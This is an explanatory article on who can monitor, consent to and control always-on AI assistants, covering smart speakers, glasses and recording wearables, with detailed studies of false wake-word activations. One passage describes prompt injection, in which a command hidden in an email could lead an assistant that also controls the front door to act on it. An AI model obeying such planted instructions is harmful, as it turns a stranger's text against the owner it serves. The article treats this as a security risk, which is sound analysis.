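# Overseeing AI assistants that run on always-on personal devices

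## What always-on assistants are and who can oversee them

An always-on assistant is an AI system on a device whose microphones, cameras or software keep running without the user starting them each time. Smart speakers were the first such devices to sell in large numbers, beginning in the mid-2010s, and companies have since put assistants into displays, glasses, pendants and pocket gadgets. Early assistants played songs and set timers. Many current ones are agents, meaning they take actions such as sending messages or unlocking doors as well as answering questions, and some keep working when nobody is talking to them.

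OpenAI is developing a home speaker that would combine most of these features. Bloomberg described it in July 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the project. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. The speaker would have no screen, but it would have a camera and other sensors to take in its surroundings, and a rechargeable battery so that people can carry it from room to room. It would use personal information such as emails to learn about its owner, and OpenAI wants it to offer help before anyone asks. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would also have mechanical parts that move on their own, to give the impression that it is alive, and that OpenAI's staff call it a computer built for AI and avoid the word "speaker".

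TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), citing Bloomberg's reporting from August, describes OpenAI's device as a metal doughnut the size of a hockey puck, costing $300 to $400, with lights that come on when it is listening and parts that move when it responds. In December the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman wrote that OpenAI is designing the device around Dots, an agent with a personality that uses ChatGPT's ability to operate a computer. Dots can read email and calendars with the user's permission, and it can shop for users who let ChatGPT's wallet feature manage their money, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026).

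Very little of this comes from OpenAI itself. The company has confirmed that it is building hardware with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, whose startup it bought for $6.5 billion, and that a working prototype exists. It has not announced the camera, the sensors, the battery, the moving parts, the use of email or the release date, which are known only from press reports. In July, Bloomberg's sources expected OpenAI to unveil the speaker in 2026 and sell it in 2027. Apple was already seeking an injunction against OpenAI's hardware business as part of a trade secrets lawsuit, which could delay the speaker. The camera and the 2027 date are probably the most reliable details, since The Information had also reported both in February, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). The price and the moving parts come only from Bloomberg.

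Suppose one of the reported doughnut-shaped devices sits on a kitchen table. Its owner bought it and clicked through the setup. Her teenage son and a visiting neighbour did neither, but they are also in view of its camera. Oversight is the ability of users, bystanders, companies and regulators to see what an assistant does, to agree to it or refuse, and to correct or stop it. It has three parts. *Monitoring* is about who can see what the assistant records and does, *consent* is about who agreed to be recorded, and *control* is about who can change, stop or switch off the device.

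Someone can have one part of oversight without the others. The neighbour may notice the light come on, which is a bit of monitoring, but have no way to refuse except by leaving the kitchen. OpenAI could presumably change how all its speakers behave with a single update, regardless of what any owner agreed to at setup.

### The path of a request

Suppose the owner of a device says its wake word (the phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Meta", that the device listens for before it starts recording) and then "tell the plumber Thursday works". This ordinary request goes through six steps before it reaches the plumber's phone, and the people who can see any of what is happening change at almost every step.

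**Sensors.** The microphones digitize sound, and the device holds the last few seconds in a small memory buffer that it continually overwrites. In normal use, nobody can listen to this buffer, including the owner. The owner can usually turn the microphones off, because most home speakers have a button or switch for this. Others in the house can do the same if they know about the button and feel entitled to press it, which a guest might not. A stranger on a train has no such control over another passenger's camera glasses.

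**The detector.** A small program on the device compares the latest second or so of sound with the wake word and computes a score. Recording starts when the score passes a threshold that the maker sets. Raising the threshold reduces false activations, which are recordings that start although nobody said the wake word or meant to address the device, but it also makes the speaker miss more people who are addressing it. A detector that computed ten scores a second would compute 864,000 a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would yield nearly one unwanted recording daily. Researchers have measured the real rates. People in the room don't see the scores. The maker doesn't see most of them either, because sound that scores below the threshold disappears from the buffer.

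The newest home devices respond to more than a wake word. Apple's HomeView, a smart display that went on sale in November 2026, recognises up to six enrolled people by voice and face, so its microphone and camera have to be working before anybody speaks to it. Apple calls this ambient sensing. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a security post in which Apple's engineers write that ambient sensing must never record audio or video or expose it to the rest of the operating system. They process the sensor data in what they call Secure Exclaves, isolated compartments that the main operating system, the apps and Apple itself cannot look into. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *애플, 표시등 없는 ‘앰비언트 모드’로 상시 감지…OS엔 메타데이터만 전달한다*, adds that only metadata passes from the compartment to the operating system and that the indicator light stays off in this mode.

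If Apple's account of its own design is accurate, the design protects the neighbour at the table fairly well, because no picture of her is sent anywhere. But she hasn't agreed to anything, and the software has to analyse her face, at least briefly, to establish that it is not one of the six. The light won't alert her to this, because Apple promises a "tamper-resistant signal" for sensors that are "fully active", and ambient sensing doesn't meet that description. The camera on a HomeView can therefore be on while the light is dark.

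**Recording.** Once the detector fires, the device keeps the sound, often including a fraction of a second from before the wake word, until it detects a pause long enough to count as the end of the request. People in the room can notice this step more easily than any other, because a light or a tone usually marks it. They can also interrupt it by saying "stop" or pressing the button. But they can't easily take back what they have already said, so the recording now includes the neighbour's remark about her divorce, which she made over the end of the sentence about the plumber.

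**Recognition and reasoning.** Software turns the sound into text and passes it to a language model, along with any other data the assistant may use, such as earlier conversations, stored preferences, the calendar and perhaps an image from the camera. If a request mentions "the plumber" and "Thursday", the model has to identify which plumber and which Thursday. With on-device processing, all of this happens inside the speaker and the data need not leave it. More often, at least part of it happens on the maker's servers. An owner with some technical skill can monitor her home network and see when encrypted data leaves and how much, but not what it contains. The maker can ordinarily read all of it, unless it uses private cloud processing, meaning servers built so that even their operator cannot read or keep the data. The maker can also replace the model without touching the device, and users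 would notice only that the answers had changed.

**The answer or action.** If the request was a question, the assistant answers aloud, and everyone within earshot can object. The message to the plumber, however, has an effect outside the room. The owner can check it first if the assistant reads it back and waits for a yes. Otherwise she finds out afterwards. With background tasks, there may be no one present at all. Meta advertises its Muse agent with the lines "You went to lunch. It went to work." Apple's executives have also presented how little users should have to interact with HomeView as part of its appeal, according to AppleInsider's *Simplicity and Siri AI are the HomeView's killer features, says Apple* (2026). Less interaction is convenient, but it also removes the moments when an owner would have seen what was about to happen and could have said no.

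Stopping an action can be harder than stopping a recording. An override is any means by which a person stops, mutes, reverses or disconnects the assistant. Unplugging a plain speaker was a complete override, but if the agent runs on a server, its task continues after the speaker is unplugged.

**The log.** Finally, the company, the device or both store a record of what the device captured, what the assistant answered and what it did. Owners can usually read part of this log in an app and delete entries. In a shared home, a device tied to one person's account lets that person read what everyone else asked. MacRumors' *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* (2026) describes how Apple has tried to avoid this with HomeView, which gives each recognised person a separate home screen and keeps their personal content private, while shared albums and music stay open to the household and its guests.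 The maker can generally see more of the log than the owner can, and some makers have had employees or contractors listen to samples. The neighbour has no account, so she can't use the app to check whether the device recorded her.

Regulators usually get involved only after the fact, since no authority watches requests as they happen. They can ask for documents and records after a complaint, order a company to delete data, fine it, or forbid a practice. These powers depend on having something to inspect. A design like Apple's, which keeps no recording from ambient sensing, leaves less to misuse but also less to check, so an investigator would have to examine the chip and the code instead of files. Owners also have less to check, and they can't open a Secure Exclave to see whether it behaves as promised.

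### From a list of commands to an agent

Amazon's Echo, the speaker that made this path familiar, went on general sale in the United States in 2015. It could do far less at the fifth step than its successors can. A speech recogniser turned the request into text, a classifier matched the text to one entry in a list of "intents", and ordinary code carried out that intent. For example, "Set a timer for ten minutes" became something like SetTimer(duration = 10 minutes). If a request matched no intent, the Echo responded with an apology. Outside developers could add intents, but they had to define each one and supply sample sentences for it.

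A patient person could have listed everything such a speaker could do. People worried mostly about who heard its recordings and how long the recordings were kept.

A current assistant has no such list. Its language model chooses tools (send a message, search the inbox, unlock the door, pay) and can use them in sequence. With 20 tools, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step sequences, even before counting differences in what each message says. An owner can't review and approve each sequence in advance. She agrees to a general description instead, so monitoring and control have to provide protection that a fixed list once did.

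An assistant that reads email has a problem the Echo of 2015 didn't have, because other people write the email. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of a message as one stream of text, so a stranger who hides a command in a message can sometimes get the assistant to carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the same assistant can read the owner's inbox and control her front door, and its maker has not put a check between the two, anyone who has her email address has a little influence over the door.

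When an assistant has memory, a recording can affect what it does months later. Something the son said in March may shape a suggestion in October, and neither he nor his mother may be able to tell which remark was behind it. Deleting the audio does not help if the assistant has already saved a sentence about it. Adding a camera affects more people, because it captures everyone who walks past, including quiet guests whom an early Echo would not have recorded.

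So the old worry about recordings remains, and there is a new one about the agent's conduct. The two need to be considered together because the agent acts on what the sensors collect. An assistant that misheard a sentence used to play the wrong song, but now it might send the misheard sentence to a plumber.

### The devices in December 2026

Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in February 2025. It runs on Echo speakers and displays, and it can converse, control devices in the home and carry out tasks with outside services. Before the rollout, Amazon removed a setting that had let some owners keep their voice recordings off its servers. Google began replacing its older Assistant with Gemini on home speakers and displays in October 2025. Gemini can also describe and search recordings from the household's security cameras, so people can ask about the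 footage aloud instead of watching it.

Apple's HomeView is a $299 display that runs the company's rebuilt Siri AI, shows camera feeds, and controls locks, thermostats and lights, according to Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Unveils HomeView*. It shows messages and calendar entries only when it recognises a user and that user's own iPhone or iPad is nearby and recently unlocked. Apple does not sell HomeView in the European Union, where Siri AI is not available. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView security camera mode spotted in Apple's software*, reported code that hints at an unannounced mode for using the display as a security camera. Apple may never release this mode, but if it did, a household that had accepted a screen in the kitchen could also have a surveillance camera there without buying or installing anything.

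Meta sells several lines of smart glasses, including Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta and Meta Ray-Ban Display. The camera models can photograph or film whatever the wearer is looking at, so most of the people they record are bystanders, meaning people recorded by a device that someone else owns or wears.

Wearable recorders vary more than the other groups. Some pendants and wristbands transcribe conversation all day; Amazon agreed to buy Bee, the maker of one such wristband, in 2025. Meta's Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device that reached the market in early December 2026, has a button that its owner presses to talk to the Muse agent or have it take notes in a meeting. It has its own 5G connection, so it works without a phone. It also has two cameras, according to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026). The Charm is only partly always-on, because its voice assistant waits for a button press before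 taking requests, while the agent tracks prices and handles scheduling in the background. Pressing the button to take notes in a meeting shows that the owner consents, but not that the other people in the room do.

### Why AI companies are building hardware

Tony Fadell, who co-created the iPhone and founded the home-device company Nest Labs, gave two reasons for OpenAI to make its own device, even though ChatGPT already runs on nearly every phone and laptop. He was interviewed by Edwards (2026) in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*. The first reason is that an assistant gives better and quicker answers when it has more of what Fadell calls context: where the user is, what is going on around them, and who is speaking. Phones already have the sensors to collect this, but Apple withholds the data from other companies on privacy grounds. Fadell concludes that AI companies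 "have to recreate the GPS, the microphones, the speakers, the cameras" in their own products. The second reason is that OpenAI will want to run some of its processing on users' devices, and Apple may not allow that on iPhones.

Fadell doesn't work for OpenAI, so his remarks are an outsider's interpretation of its motives. Edwards asked OpenAI for comment but published none. Still, Fadell's interpretation fits the device reporters have described. A company that lacks context would likely want a proactive speaker with a camera and other sensors.

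The argument probably overstates how closed the phone is. An iPhone app can already use the microphone, camera and location with the owner's permission, and an assistant can read her email through her mail account without new hardware. Apple restricts *continuous* access, especially to the camera when the app is not on the screen. That is a narrower limit than "they cannot get contextual information out of the phone", though an always-on device would provide exactly this continuous access. OpenAI also has a more ordinary reason to build hardware. Edwards notes that it hopes to displace the iPhone as the world's most popular consumer device, and a company with that ambition would want its own products even if Apple gave it full access to the phone's sensors.

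Someone who uses ChatGPT on an iPhone is dealing with two companies whose interests differ. Apple's operating system asks the user before the app may use the microphone, shows a coloured dot while the app is using it, and lets the user withdraw permission in a settings menu that OpenAI cannot edit. On its own speaker, OpenAI would write the assistant, the permission screens and the software behind the light. Amazon already has this combined control on the Echo, as does Apple on HomeView, where Secure Exclaves are in effect Apple's attempt to limit its own access. The reported lights on OpenAI's speaker would show people in the room when it is listening. Outsiders cannot judge whether those lights would depend on the microphones' power supply or on code that an update could change until OpenAI publishes the design.

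## Experiments that measured false activations

In 2019 and 2020, two university teams tested how often smart speakers record people who are not talking to them. Both played hundreds of hours of recorded speech to several speakers and counted how often each one activated when no one had said its wake word. One team also examined the software inside an Amazon Echo, which helps explain why false activations happen.

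### Inside an Echo's detector

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full access to a first-generation Echo and decrypted the traffic between it and Amazon's servers. The Echo's wake-word detection used about half of the processor's time, although the detection model they measured was smaller than 2 megabytes. The detector gave the sound in the rolling buffer a score between 0 and 1, and any score above 0.57 woke the Echo. It classed scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses, and in those cases the light stayed off and no audio left the device.

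Once a score passed 0.57, the light came on and the Echo began sending audio, including about half a second from before the wake word. A more powerful recogniser on Amazon's servers then checked the same sound. If it found no wake word, the server sent the Echo a command to stop, and the activation ended within a second or two. If the server also mistook the sound for the wake word, ten seconds or more of conversation could easily reach Amazon. Apple, Google and Microsoft also used server checks.

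Suppose the owner calls "Alexa" over the noise of a dishwasher and the detector gives the sound a score of 0.5. A minute later, a television character says "a lesson", a phrase that falsely activated an Echo in the experiments, and it also scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.57, the Echo ignores both, and with a threshold of 0.45, it responds to both. No threshold lets it respond to the owner and ignore the television, because the scores are the same. Amazon lowered the threshold to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call, accepting more risk of false activations.

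Let *t* be the threshold, *N* the number of snippets of ordinary sound the detector scores in a day, and *R* the number of times someone says the wake word. Then:

False activations per day = *N* × P(score > *t*, given ordinary sound)

Missed wake words per day = *R* × P(score ≤ *t*, given the wake word)

*R* might be 10, and *N* could be 864,000, as in the earlier example. If a lower threshold then raises the error rate on ordinary sound from one in a million to five in a million, the household gets about three and a half more unwanted recordings a day.

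The server check gives makers a reason to keep the threshold low. A server can cut off a false activation, but it can't recover a wake word that the speaker missed, because the speaker never sent that sound. A maker that wants few complaints about unresponsive speakers can therefore let the device activate too easily and have the server reject the false activations. As a result, the company receives short clips of private speech before it can reject them. Owners usually can't adjust the threshold, although Google added a setting in April 2020 that lets them change how readily its speakers respond.

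Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that the Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested the same for the other speakers they tested, except one from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which seemed to upload sounds close to its wake word for a second check while its light was off.

### How often the speakers woke by mistake

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 217 episodes of 12 Netflix shows, a total of 134 hours and 1.057 million words, at about the volume of a casual conversation. They used television because it offers hundreds of voices and comes with closed captions, which let them check by computer what the actors had said.

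The American laboratory tested a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots, two each of the second and third generations. The researchers rotated the Echo Dots through the four wake words Amazon offered: "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer". The British laboratory used the same models except the Invoke, which was not on sale there. Each laboratory played all the episodes twice, for a total of 536 hours. The American laboratory then took every clip that had set off a speaker and replayed it ten more times, or twice for the Invoke because of a service outage.

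The researchers detected activations using a camera that watched for the speakers' lights, software that searched network traffic for bursts that looked like audio, and the activation logs that Amazon and Google show to account holders. They excluded any activation if the captions contained the exact wake word within 20 seconds of it. The camera and the logs agreed on at least 96% of false activations. In four cases a speaker lit up but the company's log had no entry, and in three of those the traffic suggested that audio had left the device. An owner checking the app would have missed these four cases, but they are too few to suggest secret recording on any scale.

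The rate in the paper's abstract, 0.95 false activations an hour or 1.43 per 10,000 words, is the highest for any single pairing of a speaker and a show. It comes from a second-generation Echo Dot listening for "Echo", which activated about ten times in eleven hours of *Riverdale*.

Over all 12 shows, the Invoke had the most false activations in the American laboratory, with 54. The Echo Dot listening for "Echo" had 53 and the HomePod had 51. Dubois and colleagues pooled the two playings and counted an activation only once if it happened in both, so the Invoke must have averaged between 27 and 54 per playing. That is 0.2 to 0.4 an hour, or about 0.26 to 0.51 per 10,000 words, so even the Invoke's average was well under half the rate in the abstract.

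In earlier, preliminary findings from the same project, Dubois and colleagues reported averages of 1.5 to 19 activations per device per day, and *The Independent* ran the headline "Smart Speakers Could Accidentally Record Users up to 19 Times Per Day". A "day" here meant 24 hours of continuous television. Nineteen a day is about 0.8 an hour, so a household that watches for three hours would get two or three. That hourly rate is lower than the published peak because it averages over many shows, but it is about twice the highest average that the published counts allow. The researchers later reviewed every camera detection by hand and removed those where a light was signalling a fault, which may partly explain why the published averages are lower.

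The project had begun with a smaller pilot, which Consumer Reports described in 2019. Four Echo speakers, each with a different wake word, made 10 false recordings during nine episodes of *Gilmore Girls* and 63 during 21 hours of audiobooks. The audiobook rate was three an hour for the four together, or 0.75 per speaker. A narrator reads roughly 9,000 words an hour, so each speaker averaged less than one mistake per 10,000 words. Amazon's spokeswoman said that Echo devices wake up by mistake "in rare cases", which is fair per word, but the mistakes can still add up because a household hears a lot of words.

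### Dinner parties and a disagreement about Apple

Schönherr's team, based mainly at Ruhr University Bochum, tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers, each about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber. Light sensors on the smart speakers detected activations. The researchers played 24-hour samples from 13 sources twice each, then replayed every suspected trigger ten times to confirm it. They excluded the wake words and closely related words, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

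Schönherr and colleagues used recordings of news, people reading aloud, and real four-person dinner parties in private homes, as well as television drama. The table shows how many distinct false triggers they confirmed for the seven speakers that listened for English wake words.

| Wake word | TV shows (120 hours) | News (96 hours) | Reading aloud (72 hours) | Dinner parties (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
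| Alexa | 31 | 22 | 46 | 1 |
| Computer | 31 | 9 | 37 | 3 |
| Echo | 18 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Amazon | 38 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| OK/Hey Google | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cortana | 94 | 44 | 59 | 1 |

The dinner parties are the closest either study came to conversation at home, and the speakers ranked very differently there than they did with television. Cortana was by far the worst with television but had only one false trigger in 24 hours of dinner conversation. Google's speaker did well with television but had seven false triggers at dinner. These counts are too small to be a basis for choosing a speaker, but they suggest that a low rate with television doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation.

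The two teams also got different results for Apple's HomePod. It was among the worst speakers in the American laboratory, with 51 false activations in 134 hours of material, and among the best in Bochum, with nine in 312 hours. Method probably explains some of the difference, because the Bochum team counted a trigger only if it worked again in at least one of ten replays, and Apple's triggers were less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's. The teams also used different audio and may have tested different software. Cortana did badly in both experiments, but otherwise the results don't support a firm ranking of brands.

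Some of the differences come from the wake words themselves. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word phrases, because adding "Hey" makes a phrase less like everyday speech and takes the user almost no extra effort. But when the researchers had a computer voice speak 50,000 English words, "Echo", the shortest wake word, had fewer false triggers than "Hey Cortana", so similarity to common words matters as well as length. The language being spoken also matters. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is frequent in weather forecasts, can be mistaken for "Amazon", and in Chinese, *dàgē* ("big brother") can be mistaken for "Echo".

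### How long they recorded, and whether it happened again

Most false activations were short. Dubois and colleagues timed them by how long the device's light stayed on and found a median of up to 4 seconds, depending on the device. The longest tenth lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod and 9 on the Google Home Mini. The preliminary findings include activations of 20 to 43 seconds on the second-generation Echo Dot and the Invoke. A 40-second activation could capture a diagnosis and the patient's name, while a 4-second one may capture only a short sentence.

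The length of an upload depends partly on the server check. In Bochum, the servers accepted about half of the sounds that had falsely triggered the speakers, though this varied with the wake word. Microsoft's check was much stricter and let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 false triggers outside the dinner parties, so Cortana's false triggers mostly led to very short uploads. Counting how often a speaker's light comes on therefore doesn't measure how much of a household's conversation was uploaded.

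In the preliminary findings of Dubois and colleagues, most false activations did not recur reliably, and only 8.44% happened in at least 75% of the repeated tests. By contrast, the Bochum team found that about three quarters of triggers for Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of ten replays. But the Bochum team had already discarded the sounds that never worked again, while Dubois and colleagues kept them.

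The same sentence can produce a different result when replayed because the room adds slightly different noise each time and the detector cuts the sound at slightly different points. These differences are enough to move a score across the threshold if it is already close. The companies can also change the detector between tests. Between November 2019 and February 2020, Dubois and colleagues saw some sounds largely stop waking the Echo Dots, and they suspected that Amazon was adapting its detection to what the devices had heard. Avoiding particular words therefore won't help owners much. Someone who hears the speaker wake during a conversation and tries to reproduce the mistake will often fail, and may wrongly conclude that she imagined it.

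In their preliminary findings, the researchers reported no evidence for the common suspicion that the speakers record all the time. The published study also found no hidden wake words intended to capture particular kinds of conversation.

### From television to a home

Television audio is good for comparing devices, because researchers can play the same words to each one and repeat the test later. It also matches a common situation, since many smart speakers sit in living rooms where the television is on. But it can't give a household's daily rate of false activations, which depends on how much people talk, how far they are from the device and what language they speak.

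Families mumble, shout from the stairs and interrupt each other more than actors do. This probably matters, because Dubois and colleagues found more false activations when speech was unclear, sung or in a foreign language. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most false activations per word. A bilingual household, or one where people speak English with a strong accent, might therefore have a higher rate than the American shows produced. But homes also have long silences, and the Bochum team thought its dinner parties had fewer false triggers overall because people spoke fewer words.

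Amazon also has a defence against activations caused by television, but it doesn't work for private conversation. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of advertisements for Amazon's own products, and that Amazon's servers held a larger set. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, many Echos wake at once to the same sound, and the servers match the recordings and stop the devices. A remark at the kitchen table wakes only one Echo, so the servers have no matching recordings from other devices.

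The Boston and London researchers also reset the test speakers to factory settings, gave them fresh accounts and restarted them before each episode, so their results apply to a speaker in its first few months. The results are probably too low even for new speakers, because the researchers could not rule out activations that the camera missed.

### What the rates mean for one household

In a home where the speaker picks up 30,000 words a day from people and television combined, the peak rate of 1.43 false activations per 10,000 words would produce about 4.3 a day. If the owner makes 10 requests a day and the speaker detects an average of 9.5, it makes 13.8 recordings a day, and 31% of them are unintended. If it activates by mistake once every two days instead, the unintended share falls to 5%.

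If a device has *F* false activations a day and detects a fraction *h* of its owner's *R* daily requests, the unintended share of its activations is *F* / (*F* + *hR*). The table adds the range for the Invoke's average over all 12 shows, and an owner who makes only two requests a day.

| Household | False activations a day | Requests caught a day | Unintended share of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
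| Peak rate, 10 requests | 4.3 | 9.5 | 31% |
| Invoke's average rate, 10 requests | 0.8 to 1.5 | 9.5 | 7% to 14% |
| One mistake every two days, 10 requests | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| Peak rate, 2 requests | 4.3 | 1.9 | 69% |
| One mistake every two days, 2 requests | 0.5 | 1.9 | 21% |

The detector can be equally accurate in two homes and produce very different logs. In a guest room where hardly anyone uses the speaker, most of its recordings could be accidental. Even when accidental recordings are a small share of the total, there can be many of them, since one every two days adds up to more than 180 a year. Nobody can reasonably argue that the people recorded by accident had consented, and these recordings later became the subject of lawsuits.

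Owners of some speakers could replace these assumptions with their own figures. In 2020, Amazon and Google let users see activations that the server had rejected, which Amazon labelled "Audio was not intended for Alexa". Microsoft showed users their recordings but not the rejected ones. Apple gave users no access to their voice recordings, so a HomePod owner would have had to watch the device's light to count false activations.

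### Meta's glasses and the devices now on sale

In the newest test, Hamburg's data protection authority examined the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer glasses, publishing its findings on 10 September 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators found that "Hey Meta" and "OK Meta" worked almost exclusively when the wearer said them, which they attributed to the placement of the five microphones. False activations were rare and limited to similar-sounding words, such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses could generally detect the mistake and stop recording.

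If only the wearer can wake the device in everyday use, it is a real improvement on a speaker that anyone in the room, or a voice on television, can wake. A stranger on a train is unlikely to start a recording by saying the wrong word. But the microphones may still pick up that stranger when the wearer triggers a false activation, for example by saying "metamorphosis".

PPC Land's account gives no number of hours, words or activations, so "rare" could mean once a week or once a month. Without those numbers, the result is hard to compare with the speaker experiments. The comparison is also difficult because the wearer's own speech sets off the glasses, so a television test would find almost no false activations. Meta's companion app keeps a timestamped log of every voice command, so a volunteer could measure the rate by wearing the glasses for a month and comparing the log with her own record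 of when she meant to use them.

None of these experiments provides a rate for an Echo running Alexa+, a Google speaker running Gemini, Apple's HomeView or the later generations of Meta's glasses. The measure doesn't apply to pendants that transcribe all day, because they have no wake word. The 2020 figures may be too high for current speakers if the detectors have improved. A better language model doesn't necessarily reduce false activations, because a separate program listens for the wake word, although a better model on the server could be stricter about which recordings to reject. An assistant that accepts follow-up questions without a fresh wake word can also make errors in detecting whether the next sentence is meant for it or for someone else in the room, and a wake-word test wouldn't count those errors.

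Device makers could answer much of this without experiments that play television to the devices. Their servers already reject some activations from real homes every day. A company could publish the number of rejections per device, along with an estimate, based on a sample, of how many false activations its server check misses.

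## Wearables that record conversation all day

A wristband that transcribes all day records conversation at the kitchen table by design, whereas smart speakers did so by accident. A neighbour's remark about her divorce, which a speaker might pick up if it mistakenly recorded for four seconds, goes into the wearer's notes with everything else.

The best-known example is Amazon's Bee. In October 2026 Amazon launched two new versions, a silicone wristband that also clips to clothing and a device that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026). The wristband, Bee Frontier, costs $75 and runs for up to seven days on a charge. The phone attachment, Bee Eclipse, costs $100 and was due to go on sale later. Both prices come from a CNBC report shared in Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New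 Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026).

Amazon bought Bee in July 2025. Meta bought Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant, that December. Limitless then stopped selling the Pendant and promised existing customers at least another year of support. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, calls the Pendant perhaps the most promising of the earlier devices and suggests that this is why Meta wanted it. Friend, a pendant from a startup of the same name, listens all day so that a chatbot companion can comment by text message on what is happening. When the startup announced the device in 2024, it said it would keep no audio or transcripts beyond the chatbot's context window, the recent text that the model can take in at once.

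### What Bee and Limitless keep

The two companies describe their devices as follows.

| | Bee | Limitless Pendant |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Transcripts and summaries, no audio | Audio and transcripts |
| For how long | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them; audio can expire after a day, week, month or year |
| Signal to others | Green light | White light, which must face outward |
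| How recording stops | One press of the button, or 15 minutes of silence | The wearer turns it off |

Amazon says that Bee processes conversations in real time and never stores audio, and that nobody except the customer, "not even Amazon or Bee", can read the transcripts unless the customer shares them. This is a stronger promise than Amazon made while it was buying the startup, when its spokesperson did not say it would keep Bee's policy on audio (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

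A company that promises not to store audio may still send it elsewhere for processing. In July 2025 Bee still relied on the cloud and hoped to build a device powerful enough to do the processing itself, according to SiliconANGLE. The first Bee transcribed speech and sent the text to other companies' models, according to nextpit. A model has to process a transcript to summarise it, and Amazon does not explain in its statement where that model now runs or what prevents Amazon from reading the transcripts.

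Pausing is simple if the wearer remembers. Bee tells owners to press the button once to start or stop recording, and the light changes to match. If they forget, Bee stops after 15 minutes of silence, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. A dinner party rarely goes quiet for that long, so a forgotten Bee would probably run until the guests left. A television might keep it going after that, since nextpit reports that American testers found Bee poor at telling real conversation from TV or TikTok. One owner also complained, in a forum post titled *Bee Auto-Starts Recording after Reconnect (screen timeout)*, that Bee began recording without a button press whenever a phone running Omi, another company's app, reconnected to it. One complaint about an unofficial pairing is weak evidence, but people nearby would have had no reason to expect the recording.

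Limitless sets much stricter rules for its users than the hardware enforces. Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* requires wearers to tell everyone they record and get their consent, and to turn the Pendant off at once if anybody refuses. Wearers who record someone without consent must ask afterwards and delete the audio if the answer is no. They also must not leave the Pendant "on and recording at all times", although an always-on device makes this easy. An older help page by Liou, *How should I tell people that the Pendant is recording*, only recommended an introduction.

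### Why people wear them

Amazon says many customers bought Bee to record meetings and lectures, then began asking it questions such as "What commitments have I made that I've lost track of?" Bee can also draft emails and calendar invitations based on a conversation. Siegler thinks it is "pretty amazing" for its price, largely because it does so little. He thinks earlier AI wearables failed because they were too complicated.

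The benefit could be much larger for some people than for a busy office worker. Someone with a memory impairment could check what the doctor told her about her new medication without phoning a relative. Someone who is hard of hearing could read the parts of a conversation he missed. People who can't write quickly get notes without asking a colleague each time. Treating these users as eavesdroppers would misread the privacy problem.

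How well the devices can do this job is less certain. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, built a test from a week of simulated conversations, based on real first-person video, and a simulated year in the life of an invented person. They asked about 1,700 questions on each, and made the systems answer using only what had happened up to that point. Their original plan was to transcribe the real audio of the week, but speech recognition did so badly in noisy everyday settings that they gave up and had a language model write the dialogue. That doesn't bode well for an all-day transcript. (Several of the researchers work at RayNeo, which makes smart glasses, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.)

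Zheng and colleagues also found that a simple search over the full text beat four specialised memory systems, which compress conversations into summaries or linked facts. All of the methods struggled with questions about when something happened. A company could protect the people around the wearer by keeping only a line such as "agreed to call the plumber" and deleting the rest, but its product would probably get worse, so it has a reason to keep every word.

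### Assistants that nobody is talking to

*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) calls this kind of software an overhearing agent, meaning one that follows a conversation between people and offers help without joining in. The agent uses the text it generates to reason and never shows it to anyone. It then either calls a tool, such as one that adds a meeting to the calendar, or does nothing. It also can't ask what people meant, which makes its job harder than a chatbot's.

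In their survey, Zhu and Callison-Burch sort these agents by what activates them. Some are always active. Others wait for a button press, start under a rule (for example, when the wearer enters a meeting room), or analyse a recording afterwards. They place Bee in the last group because it produces its summary and to-do list at the end of the day. They also separate agents that only look things up from agents that change something. The newer Bee, which has access to email, has moved from the first kind towards the second.

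In an earlier experiment by Zhu, Callison-Burch and a third researcher, an agent that waited for the user to ask became active one-fifth as often as one that was always on. Fewer interruptions may also mean fewer chances to help, since people don't always know when they need help. Adding a button doesn't necessarily reduce recording, because people usually press it after the useful sentence, so the agent needs a rolling buffer of what they have just said.

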